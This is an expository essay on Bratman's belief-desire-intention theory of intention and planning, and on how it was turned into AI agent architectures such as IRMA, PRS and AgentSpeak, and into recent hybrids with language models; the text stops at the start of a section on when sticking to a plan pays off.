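# The belief-desire-intention model of agency, planning AI systems, and the lessons of group agency

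## What do intentions add to beliefs and desires?

According to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions in order to plan, and none of the three can replace another. A belief's function is to represent how things are. A desire represents how things should be, or ranks ways they could be, and one agent's desires may conflict. An intention is a commitment to a course of action that shapes the agent's later deliberation and that the agent does not readily reconsider.

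Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, developed the belief-desire-intention model in the 1980s to explain human action. Computer scientists soon designed software agents around it, and Bratman went on to write about people who act together and about institutions. This history makes the model an obvious place to start when asking what an AI system needs in order to make plans and carry them out. How well it serves that purpose depends first on what intentions contribute in humans. The theory of action that Bratman set out to replace did not treat intentions as separate from beliefs and desires.

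### Davidson's theory and the plan for next week

Suppose a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and thinks there is some in the pot. Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which set the terms of the modern debate, explains such actions with two mental states. She has a favourable attitude towards actions that get her coffee, and she believes that walking to the kitchen is such an action. Together, these states are her reason for walking there, and the walk is intentional because of how it relates to them. On this view, mentioning the intention with which she walks only redescribes the walk in light of her reason and does not refer to a further mental state.

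This works well for things people are already doing, but badly for things they only intend to do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. There is no action to redescribe, yet the intention seems real. Davidson himself came to accept, in his 1978 paper "Intending", that people have intentions for the future which no action explains. He then saw no reason to deny that the same kind of state is present when they act. Almost everything people do takes time, and a reviewer writing her first paragraph still intends to write the last one, much as she intended to write the whole review the week before.

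Davidson's new proposal was that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable, rather than a judgement that it is desirable in some respect. Bratman objects that this account cannot handle ties. A hungry donkey between two identical bales of hay (philosophers call it Buridan's ass) has no better option, and a person in that position simply picks one. If the judgement has to rank its object above every alternative, the person cannot form an intention. If it only has to rank the object no lower than the alternatives, she may intend to take both, even when she knows that she can have only one. Eugene Chislenko has answered for Davidson that the chooser can drift until one option stands out. That may work for the hay, but it works less well for two careers that are too different to count as exactly equal, where a slightly higher salary in one still does not decide the matter.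 People do make such choices, and in doing so they add something that their ranking of the options did not contain.

### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, began his explanation with intentions for the future because he saw people as planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do. Earlier philosophers had begun with intentional action and treated intentions for the future as an awkward extra. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, developed this approach into a full planning theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans and feed into further reasoning about what to do.

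His own example is a trip to the library at noon. Sinhababu (2013) quotes it at length in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* in order to attack it. A student may want to go to the library more than she wants anything else that day and still be seriously considering taking the afternoon off for a concert. Her desire, however strong, has not settled what she will do, and when noon comes she may go on deliberating.

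If she intends to go, three things change. First, she has to work out how to get there, so she reasons from the intention to take a bus to the intention to take a particular bus. Finding the steps to an adopted end in this way is called means-end reasoning. Second, her intention acts as a filter, ruling out the concert because it conflicts with her plan, before she compares its merits with anything else. Third, she goes at noon unless something relevant has happened in the meantime. An intention controls conduct when the time arrives, whereas a desire is only one influence on conduct among others.

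Bratman resisted treating the student's intention as an extra reason in favor of the library. An extra reason would be too weak, because other reasons could outweigh it, while someone who intends an end and sees that a certain step is necessary for it cannot treat that step as just one attractive possibility. It would also be too strong, because making a foolish decision could then be enough to justify acting on it.

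### Three norms

Because intentions have these roles, a planner can fail in ways that someone with only desires cannot. Bratman's theory has a norm against each of three such failures.

A person's intentions should be what Bratman calls strongly consistent, meaning that her whole plan could be realised while all her beliefs are true. Weak consistency requires only that her intentions fit together into one plan that could be realised. In Bratman's example, a man wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows that he cannot do both. He can rationally have both desires, but he makes a mistake if he intends to do both.

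Means-end coherence requires that a person who intends an end, and believes she will reach it only if she also intends a certain means, intend that means. Someone is incoherent if she intends to fly abroad on Friday and knows she must first renew her passport, but doesn't intend to renew it. The norm forbids this combination, so she can satisfy it either by intending to renew her passport or by giving up the trip. In his later work, Bratman used this point to explain how the norm can bind without turning every intention into a reason to act.

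Intentions should be stable. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a volume of essays on Bratman's work, this means roughly that a person should not abandon an intention while she still believes that her reasons adequately support it. If a man has good enough reasons for choosing green paint for his kitchen, reconsidering the choice every time he passes a paint shop will only delay the painting. New information may make it sensible to reconsider an intention, but reconsidering it may or may not lead to revising it. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes the two with the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and then learns that a favourite artist will play near Washington. She may reconsider and still go to New York. If she chooses the concert instead, she also has to revise her plan by cancelling the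 hotel and selling the tickets.

Other things equal, the consistency norm rules out intending to do something while believing that one will not do it. It does not require people to believe that they will succeed. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that he is absent-minded, especially on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, so his intention does not violate the norm.

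In another example from the same paper, an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are hard, and he doubts that he will hit either target. He also knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. He hits the first target through skill, in the way he was trying to, and most people would agree that he hit it intentionally. If doing something intentionally always requires an intention to do it, then he intended to hit the first target. He must also have intended to hit the second, since his attitude to both was the same. He knew that those intentions could not both succeed, so under the norm he was irrational. But his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that the man intended something else, perhaps to try for each target, and that people can do intentionally what they did not, strictly, intend.

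Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that look like intentions, since Bratman needs a further attitude, a "guiding desire", for the player to have towards each target. A critic can instead say that the player intends to hit both targets, and that the demand for consistency gives way when there is something to gain by violating it. The case therefore does not prove that the demand is strict. But both sides accept that there is ordinarily pressure towards consistency, which is all that the coordinating role of plans requires.

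### Partial plans and side effects

The plans Bratman has in mind are nearly always partial, meaning that they are sets of linked intentions that leave details and timing to be filled in later. Cariani gives the example of a person who has to feed a family of four over a weekend and intends to shop, cook pasta on Saturday and make a salad on Sunday. The shopper intends to buy cheese but hasn't decided how much. The shopping has to come before the cooking, but the plan doesn't specify whether to pick up the pasta or the oil first. These gaps are useful because they let the planner wait for information, such as whether the shop has run out of something. Meanwhile, the planner can use the settled parts to tell which questions still need an answer and which can be ignored.

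A plan also need not include everything a person expects to result from it. Bratman developed this distinction with two cases from the ethics of war, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children in it, terrorise the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. After much worry, he has decided that the military gain outweighs this harm. Both men expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

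The roles of intention help explain this distinction. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is full. He has to rule out an otherwise useful troop movement if it would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. If the children moved to another building, he would have to change his target. Strategic Bomber has none of these problems. He counted the deaths as a reason against bombing when he deliberated, but once he has decided, nothing in his plan depends on them.

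None of this makes the deaths accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the people inside intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted to harm them. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the story of the two bombers leaves too much open about their circumstances and psychology to support the moral conclusions philosophers have drawn from it. His objection is strongest against the doctrine that killing as a side effect is sometimes permissible where killing as a means is not. Bratman was interested in the bombers' psychology, and they still differ in what each must go on to plan.

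### Why have intentions at all?

An agent with unlimited computing power might not need intentions, because at each instant it could compute which available action had the highest expected utility and take it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that for real agents such computations take time, and more time the more complicated they are. While an agent deliberates, the world may change in ways that undermine the assumptions it started from. An agent that settles some questions and leaves them settled has fewer options to examine and can spend its limited time on what remains.

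The other half of Bratman's case is that intentions help people coordinate. A person buys a train ticket in March because she can count on herself to travel in April, and her sister can arrange to meet the train for the same reason. Someone who reconsidered every choice each morning could not carry out a long project. Deciding in advance also helps when there will be no time to think, or when temptation is likely to distort the thinking. Bratman calls the ability to settle on plans a kind of universal means, since it is useful for very different goals. The argument from coordination does not depend wholly on the argument from limited time, because however fast the traveller could recalculate, her sister would still need to know which train to meet.

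This defence shows that a general habit of keeping to one's plans pays off over a lifetime, but not why a person should keep to a plan when she can see that doing so will bring no benefit. Kieran Setiya has pressed this objection, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the old term "rule worship" for the mistake that the defence risks. In later work Bratman went beyond usefulness, arguing that consistency and coherence are part of governing one's own life, which has value in itself. Millgram, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, describes Bratman as treating a handful of such requirements as constitutive of plans. On that view, a state that was under no pressure towards consistency would hardly count as a plan.

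*Two teleological creation myths* recounts a different worry, raised by David Velleman, another philosopher of action. Many intentional actions are spontaneous, such as catching a cup as it slides off a table. The intention involved, if there is one, does not result from earlier deliberation, lead to further planning or help anyone coordinate. If intentions exist to provide those benefits, it is unclear why spontaneous actions should involve them. Bratman has allowed that there may be intentional action without intention. That is a real weakness in a theory of all intentional action, but it matters less for an account of planning, which was never meant to cover spontaneous actions.

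### Are intentions made of something else?

Some philosophers accept most of Bratman's description but deny that it reveals a third kind of state. Velleman holds that an intention is a kind of belief. In his early version, it is an expectation that tends to make itself true, because people have a general desire to know what they are doing and so are inclined to do what they expect to do. This view has some support from the fact that it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go". It may also explain the norms on intention, since beliefs already have to be consistent. Holton (2009) states the difficulty for Bratman in *Velleman on Intention*, lecture notes for a course on moral psychology. If people do not in general believe that they will do what they intend, it is not obvious how intentions help them to coordinate, or why intentions have to be consistent.

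Bratman's bookstore example supports his view, as does what he called the problem of promiscuity. If people are moved to fulfil their expectations about themselves, a man who expects to trip over the step should feel some pull towards tripping. Davidson had already noticed that the reasons for intending to do something are in general quite different from the reasons for believing that one will do it. Velleman's theory is probably strongest in explaining consistency. Its explanation of means-end coherence is weaker, because coherence requires someone to intend the necessary means, and a requirement on beliefs would at most lead her to believe that she will take them.

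Michael Ridge tried a different reduction, which uses only familiar kinds of desire and belief. He pairs the desire to do something with a desire not to deliberate about it further unless new and relevant information turns up. The second desire is meant to make intentions stable without introducing a new kind of mental state. Neil Sinhababu shares Ridge's aim but thinks the second desire misdescribes the experience of intending. Desires direct attention towards whatever bears on their satisfaction, so a person who wanted not to deliberate would watch her own mind for signs of deliberation, and people who have made up their minds do not usually do that. They also need not care whether they deliberate again. Someone with an idle afternoon may have an intention and still be indifferent to thinking the matter over again.

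Sinhababu gives a simpler account, in which an intention is a desire for an outcome accompanied by a belief. The person believes that a certain situation will arise and that acting in a certain way in it would make the outcome more likely. Once she thought the situation had arrived, the desire and the belief would together cause her to act, without further reasoning. He then goes through Bratman's list. Desires already draw attention to the causes of what is desired, so someone who intends to reach the library will naturally start thinking about buses. People seldom reopen their decisions, but this needs no special explanation, since they leave most of their states of mind alone until something disturbs them. Conflicting options drop out because a person who intends to do something usually believes that she will do it, and it makes little sense to plan to be in one place at noon when she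 expects to be in another.

Sinhababu also claims an advantage over Bratman in explaining why some intentions are firmer than others. In one example, a woman called Susie has decided to leave her boyfriend, knowing exactly how he will plead with her. When he pleads as she expected, she changes her mind. She has learned nothing new, but the vivid sight of him has strengthened a desire. Sinhababu can explain an intention's firmness by the steadiness of the desires in it, and he thinks it unclear how Bratman could explain it.

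The weak point seems to be the explanation of the filter, which depends on the belief that one will act. The absent-minded cyclist has no such belief, yet he would still be making a mistake if he arranged to be somewhere else when he plans to be in the bookstore. Sinhababu can reply that such cases are rare. He also says that he is not offering a theory of what makes action rational, which leaves the norms largely unexplained. Still, his proposal remains a serious competitor as an account of what human intentions consist of.

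Designing or assessing an agent may not require settling whether intentions consist of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies to Velleman and Ridge that even if they do, a designer can have good reason to single intentions out, because intentions and mere desires plausibly play different roles in how the agent works. Sinhababu concedes much of this. He claims only that human intentions are built from desires and beliefs, and he allows that there could be artificial intelligences whose intentions are not. Cariani's reply means that someone who finds beliefs and desires in a system still has to find out whether anything in it plays the role of an intention, though it leaves open what human intentions are.

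Cariani's reply fits best with functionalism, the view that a mental state's kind depends on what it does in a system, not on what the system is made of. A functionalist will count something as an intention if it prompts reasoning about means, filters options and controls conduct in the right way, whether it is a pattern in a brain or an entry in a computer's memory. Interpretationism, by contrast, is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. An interpretationist considers conduct as a whole and does not require a separate inner part for each belief or desire.

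### Two senses of "planning"

In a footnote to the 1984 paper, Bratman notes that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure, something like a list of which actions to take in which circumstances, or the state of a person who has adopted such a structure. "Planning" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean searching for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal, or being committed to a course of action and organising what one does over time around it.

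Finding a plan and committing to one can occur separately. A reader who solves the chess problem in the newspaper has found a sequence of moves but doesn't intend to make them, because there is no game. A route finder can compute five ways to the airport without being committed to any of them. A tourist may follow an itinerary that a travel agent drew up, and so have a plan without having searched for one.

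The ambiguity matters because research on AI planning developed around search. Bratman and colleagues observed in 1988 that the planning systems of the time typically constructed plans before, and separately from, carrying them out. Bratman's theory is about commitment, which covers what an agent does with a plan between adopting it and finishing it, including what it declines to think about. A system's skill at finding good sequences of actions is therefore not by itself evidence that it has intentions in his sense.

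## How was the model turned into a design for machines?

By the mid-1980s, AI researchers had good methods for finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and decision theorists had a precise account of how to choose among options that were already specified. A robot in a changing environment has to do both kinds of reasoning in limited time. Bratman and colleagues designed their 1988 architecture to connect the two, using the agent's existing plans to limit how much of each it has to do. Computer scientists later called the design IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture.

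Bratman's co-authors, David Israel and Martha Pollack, worked at SRI International, a research institute near Stanford. In their acknowledgements, they thank Philip Cohen, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, fellow members of a project on rational agency. Cohen was working on a logical definition of intention, and Georgeff and Lansky had already built a program with explicit intentions. The architecture, the logics and the programs were developed alongside one another, which helps to explain why they preserve different parts of Bratman's theory.

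### The parts of IRMA

IRMA stores the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately, with the intentions structured into larger plans. A fourth store, the plan library, contains recipes, which are beliefs about which actions produce which effects under which conditions. A robot may have three recipes for reaching the fourth floor without intending to go there. IRMA thus implements Bratman's distinction between a plan as an abstract structure and a plan that someone has adopted by storing the two in different places.

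Four processes work on these stores. The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in each partial plan. It can run at any time, but it must run when a plan is about to fail for lack of a means. The opportunity analyzer proposes options that serve no existing plan. It responds to changes the agent notices, which may offer a chance to satisfy a desire or avoid a threat.

Options from both sources go to the filtering process, which has two components working in parallel. The compatibility filter checks whether an option fits the agent's existing plans. Options that fit go on to the deliberation process, which weighs them against each other and produces new intentions. The filter override, a test that takes little computation, contains a set of conditions under which the agent should be willing to reconsider its plans. If an incompatible option meets one of these conditions, the deliberation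 process compares it with the intention it conflicts with. Otherwise, the agent considers it no further.

The compatibility filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would use up the time it is meant to save. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could check only times and places, ruling out options that overlap with actions the agent already intends. A computer can do this quickly for an important class of cases. They would also accept an imperfect filter, either a "leaky" one that lets some incompatible options through or a "clogged" one that blocks some compatible ones.

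The more detailed a plan is, the more options the filter excludes. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can still plan to buy a book, because she may pay by card, but she cannot plan to buy it with cash. An agent that fills in its plans too early shuts out options it could have kept, so a designer has a reason to leave plans partial even when the agent has time to complete them.

### A delivery robot gets a second request

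Suppose a delivery robot has adopted a plan to bring a parcel to a laboratory on the fourth floor by noon. At 11.30 the plan doesn't yet include a route. The means-end reasoner finds recipes in the plan library for taking either of two lifts and proposes both. Neither conflicts with anything else the robot intends, so both pass the compatibility filter. The deliberation process compares them, and the robot adds an intention to take the west lift, which is closer.

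At 11.40 an archivist in the basement asks the robot to move some boxes, which would take half an hour. The opportunity analyzer turns her request into an option. The compatibility filter compares the times and finds that the robot can't do this job and be on the fourth floor by noon. The override conditions cover only medical emergencies and fire alarms, so the robot carries on towards the lift without considering whether the boxes matter more than the parcel. They may matter more, but the robot runs that risk so that it doesn't have to weigh every request it receives.

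If the message had instead been a request for a defibrillator on the second floor, the option would still have failed the compatibility filter, but it would have triggered the override and opened the parcel delivery to reconsideration. The robot might still keep its plan, for instance because another robot with a defibrillator is already there. If it goes to help, it gives up the noon delivery and the intention to take the west lift, which served only that delivery. Its desire to deliver parcels remains and can lead to a new plan for the afternoon once the emergency is over.

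This design keeps most of Bratman's account of what intentions do but gives less attention to one role. A person who plans to attend a meeting can base further plans on the assumption that she will be there. The 1988 paper mentions this role but concentrates on means-end reasoning and filtering. Its conclusion also lists procedures that a designer would still have to supply, including ways to notice that a plan lacks a means and to monitor plans as beliefs change.

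The designer has to be most precise about the override. Bratman could tell people to keep their intentions while their reasons still seemed adequate, and leave them to recognise when they no longer did. The designer has to give a robot conditions for reconsidering that it can check without deliberating.

### Intention as a persistent goal

An architecture lists parts and connections but doesn't define what it is to have an intention. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention in formal logic, and the definition could serve as a specification for artificial agents. It starts from belief and choice. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, where each world is one complete course of events. The agent chooses some of those worlds, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones.

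Commitment enters with the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it meets two conditions:

1. It has the goal that *p* will be true at some later time, and it believes that *p* is not true now.
2. It will not drop this goal before it believes either that *p* has become true or that *p* will never be true.

An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of doing the action immediately after believing that it is about to do it. The condition about belief excludes accidents. If the delivery robot bumps into a shelf and the parcel happens to fall into the right tray, the robot has not done what it intended.

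These conditions describe a very stubborn agent. The robot would have to keep trying to deliver the parcel even after the laboratory cancelled the order, because the parcel had not arrived and still could. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow an intention to depend on other beliefs and goals. A robot that intends to deliver the parcel because the laboratory wants it may also drop the intention if it stops believing that the laboratory wants the parcel.

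The definition keeps Bratman's idea that intentions last, and it states precise conditions for giving one up. It drops his claim that intention is a third kind of state, and instead builds intention from a goal, some beliefs and a pattern in how the goal persists. This resembles the reductions of intention that Ridge and Sinhababu proposed for humans, although Cohen and Levesque were trying to capture the roles that Bratman had described.

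The treatment of side effects shows a weakness in the reduction. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. The filling comes with pain in all the worlds she considers possible, so the pain is also in all the worlds she chooses and counts as one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque reply that it need not be a persistent goal, because she would drop it if she learned of a painless method, without thinking that she had achieved it or that it had become impossible. But this reply depends on her being able to change her mind about whether fillings hurt, and someone who would always believe that they do still seems not to intend the pain.

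### A tree of possible futures

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who was by then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, wanted a logic in which a patient could be certain that treatment would hurt without having to intend the pain. They treated intentions as basic, like beliefs and goals, instead of defining them in terms of the other two. They also modeled each possible world as a tree with one past and many futures, rather than a single line of events, with branches representing the agent's choices.

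The tree separates what the agent can choose from what it doesn't know. If the delivery robot is unsure whether the west lift works, it considers two trees possible, one for each case. Within each tree, it can go to either lift or wait. An outcome is "optional" if it occurs on at least one branch and "inevitable" if it occurs on all of them. The logic also labels events as successes or failures, because a failed attempt has its own consequences. Rao and Georgeff point out that a thief who tries and fails to rob a bank leaves the world in a different state from one who never tries.

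Goals and intentions come from pruning these trees. Each tree that the agent considers possible must have a goal tree containing only the futures the agent wants, and then an intention tree containing only the futures it has committed to pursuing. Unlike desires, goals must be consistent with each other, and the agent must believe that it can achieve them, but not necessarily that it will. This allows for Bratman's absent-minded cyclist, who intends to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will.

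In another respect the logic is stricter than Bratman, because an agent can intend only what it believes it can achieve. A robot that can reach the fourth floor only by lift, and isn't sure whether any lift works, therefore cannot intend to go there. Bratman would allow the intention, since he requires only that the robot's plans be compatible with its beliefs.

Rao and Georgeff's logic allows the toothache patient to intend the filling without intending the pain, as they wanted, but for a technical reason. Besides the pruned trees, an agent may have goal trees that correspond to nothing it believes possible. If one of these contains a painless filling, then pain does not occur in every goal tree, so it does not count as a goal and she need not intend it. Bratman's account is more informative because he explains that if she did intend the pain, she would have to look for ways to bring it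 about.

Treating intentions as separate states let Rao and Georgeff write different rules for when an agent gives one up.

| Rule of commitment | The agent keeps its intention until... | What the delivery robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has succeeded | keeps trying even when someone reports that the parcel is destroyed |
| Single-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | gives up once it accepts the report |
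| Open-minded | it believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | also gives up if it drops the goal because the laboratory cancels the order |

Since an agent in this logic can't intend what it believes to be impossible, the blind robot has to reject the report about the parcel. "BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice", a 1995 paper by the same two authors, accepts this and describes a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. Designers can also mix the rules, for example by making a robot open-minded about which parcels to deliver but single-minded about its chosen route.

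Rao and Georgeff then ask what each kind of agent is bound to achieve. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blind agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded. Rao and Georgeff admit that this result is less useful than it looks. The proof never uses the assumption that agents act on their intentions, so the conclusion would hold even for a robot that never acted on its intentions. They prove a better result for a single-minded agent. If it performs only intended actions and keeps believing as it acts that the goal is still reachable, it will come to believe that it has succeeded. This result doesn't cover cases where an unexpected event convinces the agent that its goal is unreachable.

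Both logics also lose Bratman's original reason for intentions, which was that people can't think everything through. An agent in these logics believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this problem, which most logics of this kind share. Their rules also cover when an agent gives up an intention, but not when it should reconsider one. A single-minded robot keeps its intention while it believes success is possible, but the rule doesn't determine whether it should spend the next minute going to the lift or checking whether the trip is still a good idea.

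### The Procedural Reasoning System

While the logicians worked on definitions, Georgeff, Lansky and others at SRI were building the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a program for controlling machines in changing environments. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes its use on a mobile robot. The program represented the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so it could reason about them as well as act on them. The robot could also start acting on a plan before working out all the details.

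PRS keeps a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of plans and a record of the plans it is carrying out. Each plan describes a procedure and the situation that calls for it. An interpreter connects these parts by repeating a short cycle, which the 1995 paper sets out in simplified form. In plain words, it runs roughly as follows:

```
load the initial beliefs, goals and plan library
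repeat:
    options = plans that suit the latest events and current beliefs
    chosen = deliberate(options)
    add chosen to intentions
    carry out a step of an intention
    take in new events
    drop goals and intentions that are achieved or impossible
```

The cycle preserves two things Bratman cared about. Intentions remain in memory from one round to the next, so the agent doesn't start from nothing each time. The agent also takes in new events between steps, so it can respond to a change before it has finished a long plan. The cycle's last line is a practical version of single-minded commitment.

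The best-known application was a fault-diagnosis system for the space shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that help steer the craft. It had more than a hundred plans and over a thousand facts about the thrusters' condition. Mission controllers wrote the plans specific to the thrusters. Its developers tested it on a simulator, and a version monitored the thrusters on the shuttle Discovery. Telecom Australia had a PRS-based system for managing its network. Other developers used PRS and its successor dMARS in air-combat simulation.

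*The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues published in 1999, gives an engineer's explanation of why such systems worked. Georgeff argues that a belief in a program can be as ordinary as the value of a variable or an entry in a database. The program needs beliefs because it detects only part of the world at a time and has to store information about the rest. A goal can be equally simple, but it records why the program is carrying out a task. Conventional software keeps no such record, so it can't recover from a failure unless the programmer has foreseen it. A traveller who misses a train can find another way because she remembers where she wants to go. Intentions, on this account, may just be running processes that the system can interrupt.

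Almost no human psychology remains in this description. Georgeff argues that a program with limited information and time has to store the three states, and his argument doesn't depend on calling them beliefs, goals and intentions.

On the same panel, Pollack also points out that a program can use the vocabulary without working as Bratman thought people do. She separates models that use beliefs, desires and intentions in some way from those, like IRMA, in which existing intentions stop the agent from fully considering options that conflict with them. A designer can build either kind in PRS, a programming environment. Georgeff and colleagues include a comparison with Soar, an architecture that came out of cognitive psychology. Milind Tambe, who had worked on Soar for twelve years, maps its selected operators to intentions and finds that they too limit which new options the system considers.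 Two research traditions arrived at similar structures, which is some evidence that the structure is useful.

### AgentSpeak and the missing filter

In 1996 Rao introduced AgentSpeak, a small programming language meant to bring the logic and systems such as PRS closer together. An AgentSpeak program consists mainly of beliefs and plans, and each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body. Two plans for the delivery robot might look like this:

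```
+!deliver(Parcel, Room) : holding(Parcel) & lift_working
    <- !take_lift(Room);
       hand_over(Parcel).

+!deliver(Parcel, Room) : holding(Parcel) & not lift_working
    <- !take_ramp(Room);
       hand_over(Parcel).
```

The trigger, before the colon, is a new goal to deliver a parcel. The condition comes next, and the lines after the arrow are the body. When the goal arises, the interpreter finds the plans with a matching trigger, discards those whose condition does not follow from the robot's beliefs and adopts one of the rest as an intention. The exclamation mark before `take_lift` introduces a subgoal. The interpreter doesn't choose a plan for this subgoal until it reaches that step, so the robot's plan stays partial in the way Bratman described.

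In AgentSpeak, the archivist's request would create a second goal, and if the plan library contained a plan for moving boxes, the robot could adopt that plan as well. The basic interpreter does not check whether the two intentions can both succeed, so it may alternate between their steps, sending the robot first towards the fourth floor and then towards the basement. A programmer can prevent this by adding a condition to the plan for moving boxes, but then the programmer has to spot the conflict, which in IRMA was the job of the compatibility filter.

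Most BDI programs also simplify desires, keeping no lasting representation of goals. In AgentSpeak, a goal appears mainly as an event that triggers a plan, and an agent can drop a whole intention even when it has neither achieved the goal nor come to believe it impossible. This is weaker than single-minded commitment, and the agent loses some of the ability to recover from failure that was Georgeff's reason for giving agents goals.

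### Who makes the plans?

These programs differ most from human planners in where their plans come from. A classical BDI program selects from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance, and it does not invent new ones. If the delivery robot finds the lift broken and the ramp blocked, and its library has no other plan, it cannot deliver the parcel. A person might think of asking someone to carry it upstairs.

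Means-end reasoning in Bratman's sense includes working out such steps. IRMA assigned this work to a means-end reasoner, although the 1988 paper did not say how to build one. PRS and AgentSpeak mostly replace it with looking up recipes in a library. The agent still decides which recipe to use and when, and it combines recipes by choosing one for each subgoal as it arises. This can produce sequences of actions that no programmer wrote out in full, but each piece comes from the library. The basic cycle also doesn't check in advance whether the pieces will work together, so a robot may use up its battery halfway through a job.

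Relying on stored plans was a reasonable choice at the time. Georgeff and colleagues defend stored plans on the same grounds as stored intentions, since a system with limited resources shouldn't work out every plan from first principles. Handwritten plans also let an expert check in advance what the system may do, which matters on a spacecraft. But because people wrote the plans, success with PRS is evidence about committing to plans and carrying them out, and very little evidence about finding them. The AI planning programs that Bratman and colleagues criticised could search for new sequences of actions, but they assumed that the world wouldn't change in the meantime.

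Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, still describe plans in most BDI systems as fixed in advance. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) makes the same criticism of AgentSpeak and proposes generating its plans automatically. The designer states a goal in a logic that can express what some agents can achieve whatever the others do, and the method derives a plan from it. A robot's plan could then account for other robots competing for the lift. The designer still has to describe the situation and the goal formally, which is much easier for a lift than for an office full of people.

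### Adding machine learning and language models

By 1999, critics also commonly complained that the basic BDI model seemed unsuited to systems that must learn and adapt. Pollack answered that a theory of how intentions focus reasoning has to be compatible with learning but need not explain it. Many researchers have since tried to combine BDI models with learning. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that do this and sorted them by the part of the BDI agent that uses machine learning.

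Sixty-two of the 98 papers concern planning, and 51 of those use machine learning to generate plans from scratch. Only three papers use it to filter intentions, and none uses it explicitly to generate the options an agent will consider. About half of the 98 rely on large language models in some way. These numbers depend on how Agiollo and Omicini sorted the papers, since they included systems whose designers never mention BDI if the parts seemed to correspond. Even so, the research has gone mostly into inventing plans, an ability classical BDI programs lacked, and hardly at all into the filter, the most distinctive part of Bratman's theory. Agiollo and Omicini suspect that researchers avoid steps such as belief revision because these need verifiable output, and most machine-learning models are hard to check.

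In some hybrids, the BDI agent still makes the decisions and the learned component only advises it. In one 2021 system from the survey, a learned decision tree suggests an action, and the agent stores the suggestion as a belief. The agent then decides whether to follow it or rely on knowledge supplied by an expert. In two systems from 2025, a language model turns what a person says into goals, but the agent still selects plans by entirely symbolic methods. These designs are easy to inspect, but they are still limited by the handwritten library.

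*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a design that goes a little further. Developers write each plan, and the conditions for using it, in a restricted form of ordinary language. A language-inference model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checks these conditions against the agent's beliefs, which are also in words. If no plan fits, the agent falls back on a policy it has learned by trial and error. A robot that faces a blocked ramp would then still act, but it would not necessarily have a new plan, because a learned policy can pick one action after another without committing the agent to any course of action.

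Other designers have a language model write the plans and use separate software to manage commitment to them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) matches beliefs to the system's memory and its record of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to the plans and tool calls in progress. A plan the model drafts becomes an intention only if the separate software adopts it. That software also monitors whether the conditions for the plan still hold and applies rules about when to reconsider it.

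His main example is a system that manages the batteries of a fleet of self-driving vehicles. When one of them overheats, the model suggests recent fast charging in hot weather as a possible cause. It proposes fetching more detailed temperature data, running a simulation and, if the risk is high enough, reducing the vehicle's power. A verifier compares the explanation with known faults, and another component checks each command before anything runs. A supervisor can then approve the reduction in power, which is reversible. If any check fails, the system takes no action and calls a human.

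Nowaczyk offers this as guidance for designers, not as an experimental result. The division of labour is close to IRMA's, with the language model in place of the means-end reasoner, but the checks have to catch more. IRMA's compatibility filter only had to find conflicts between an option and the agent's existing plans, and in PRS a person had normally read every recipe before the system used it. When a model writes a new plan for each case, nobody has read it, so the software that decides whether to adopt the plan has to check that it is good as well as that it fits.

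## When does a machine do better by sticking to a plan?

A delivery robot that ignores the archivist's request may be ignoring the more important job. To a decision theorist, this looks like a design defect. If the robot had unlimited computing power, it could work out the best action afresh at every moment. A stored intention would then contribute nothing, because the robot would either arrive at its old plan again or find a better one.

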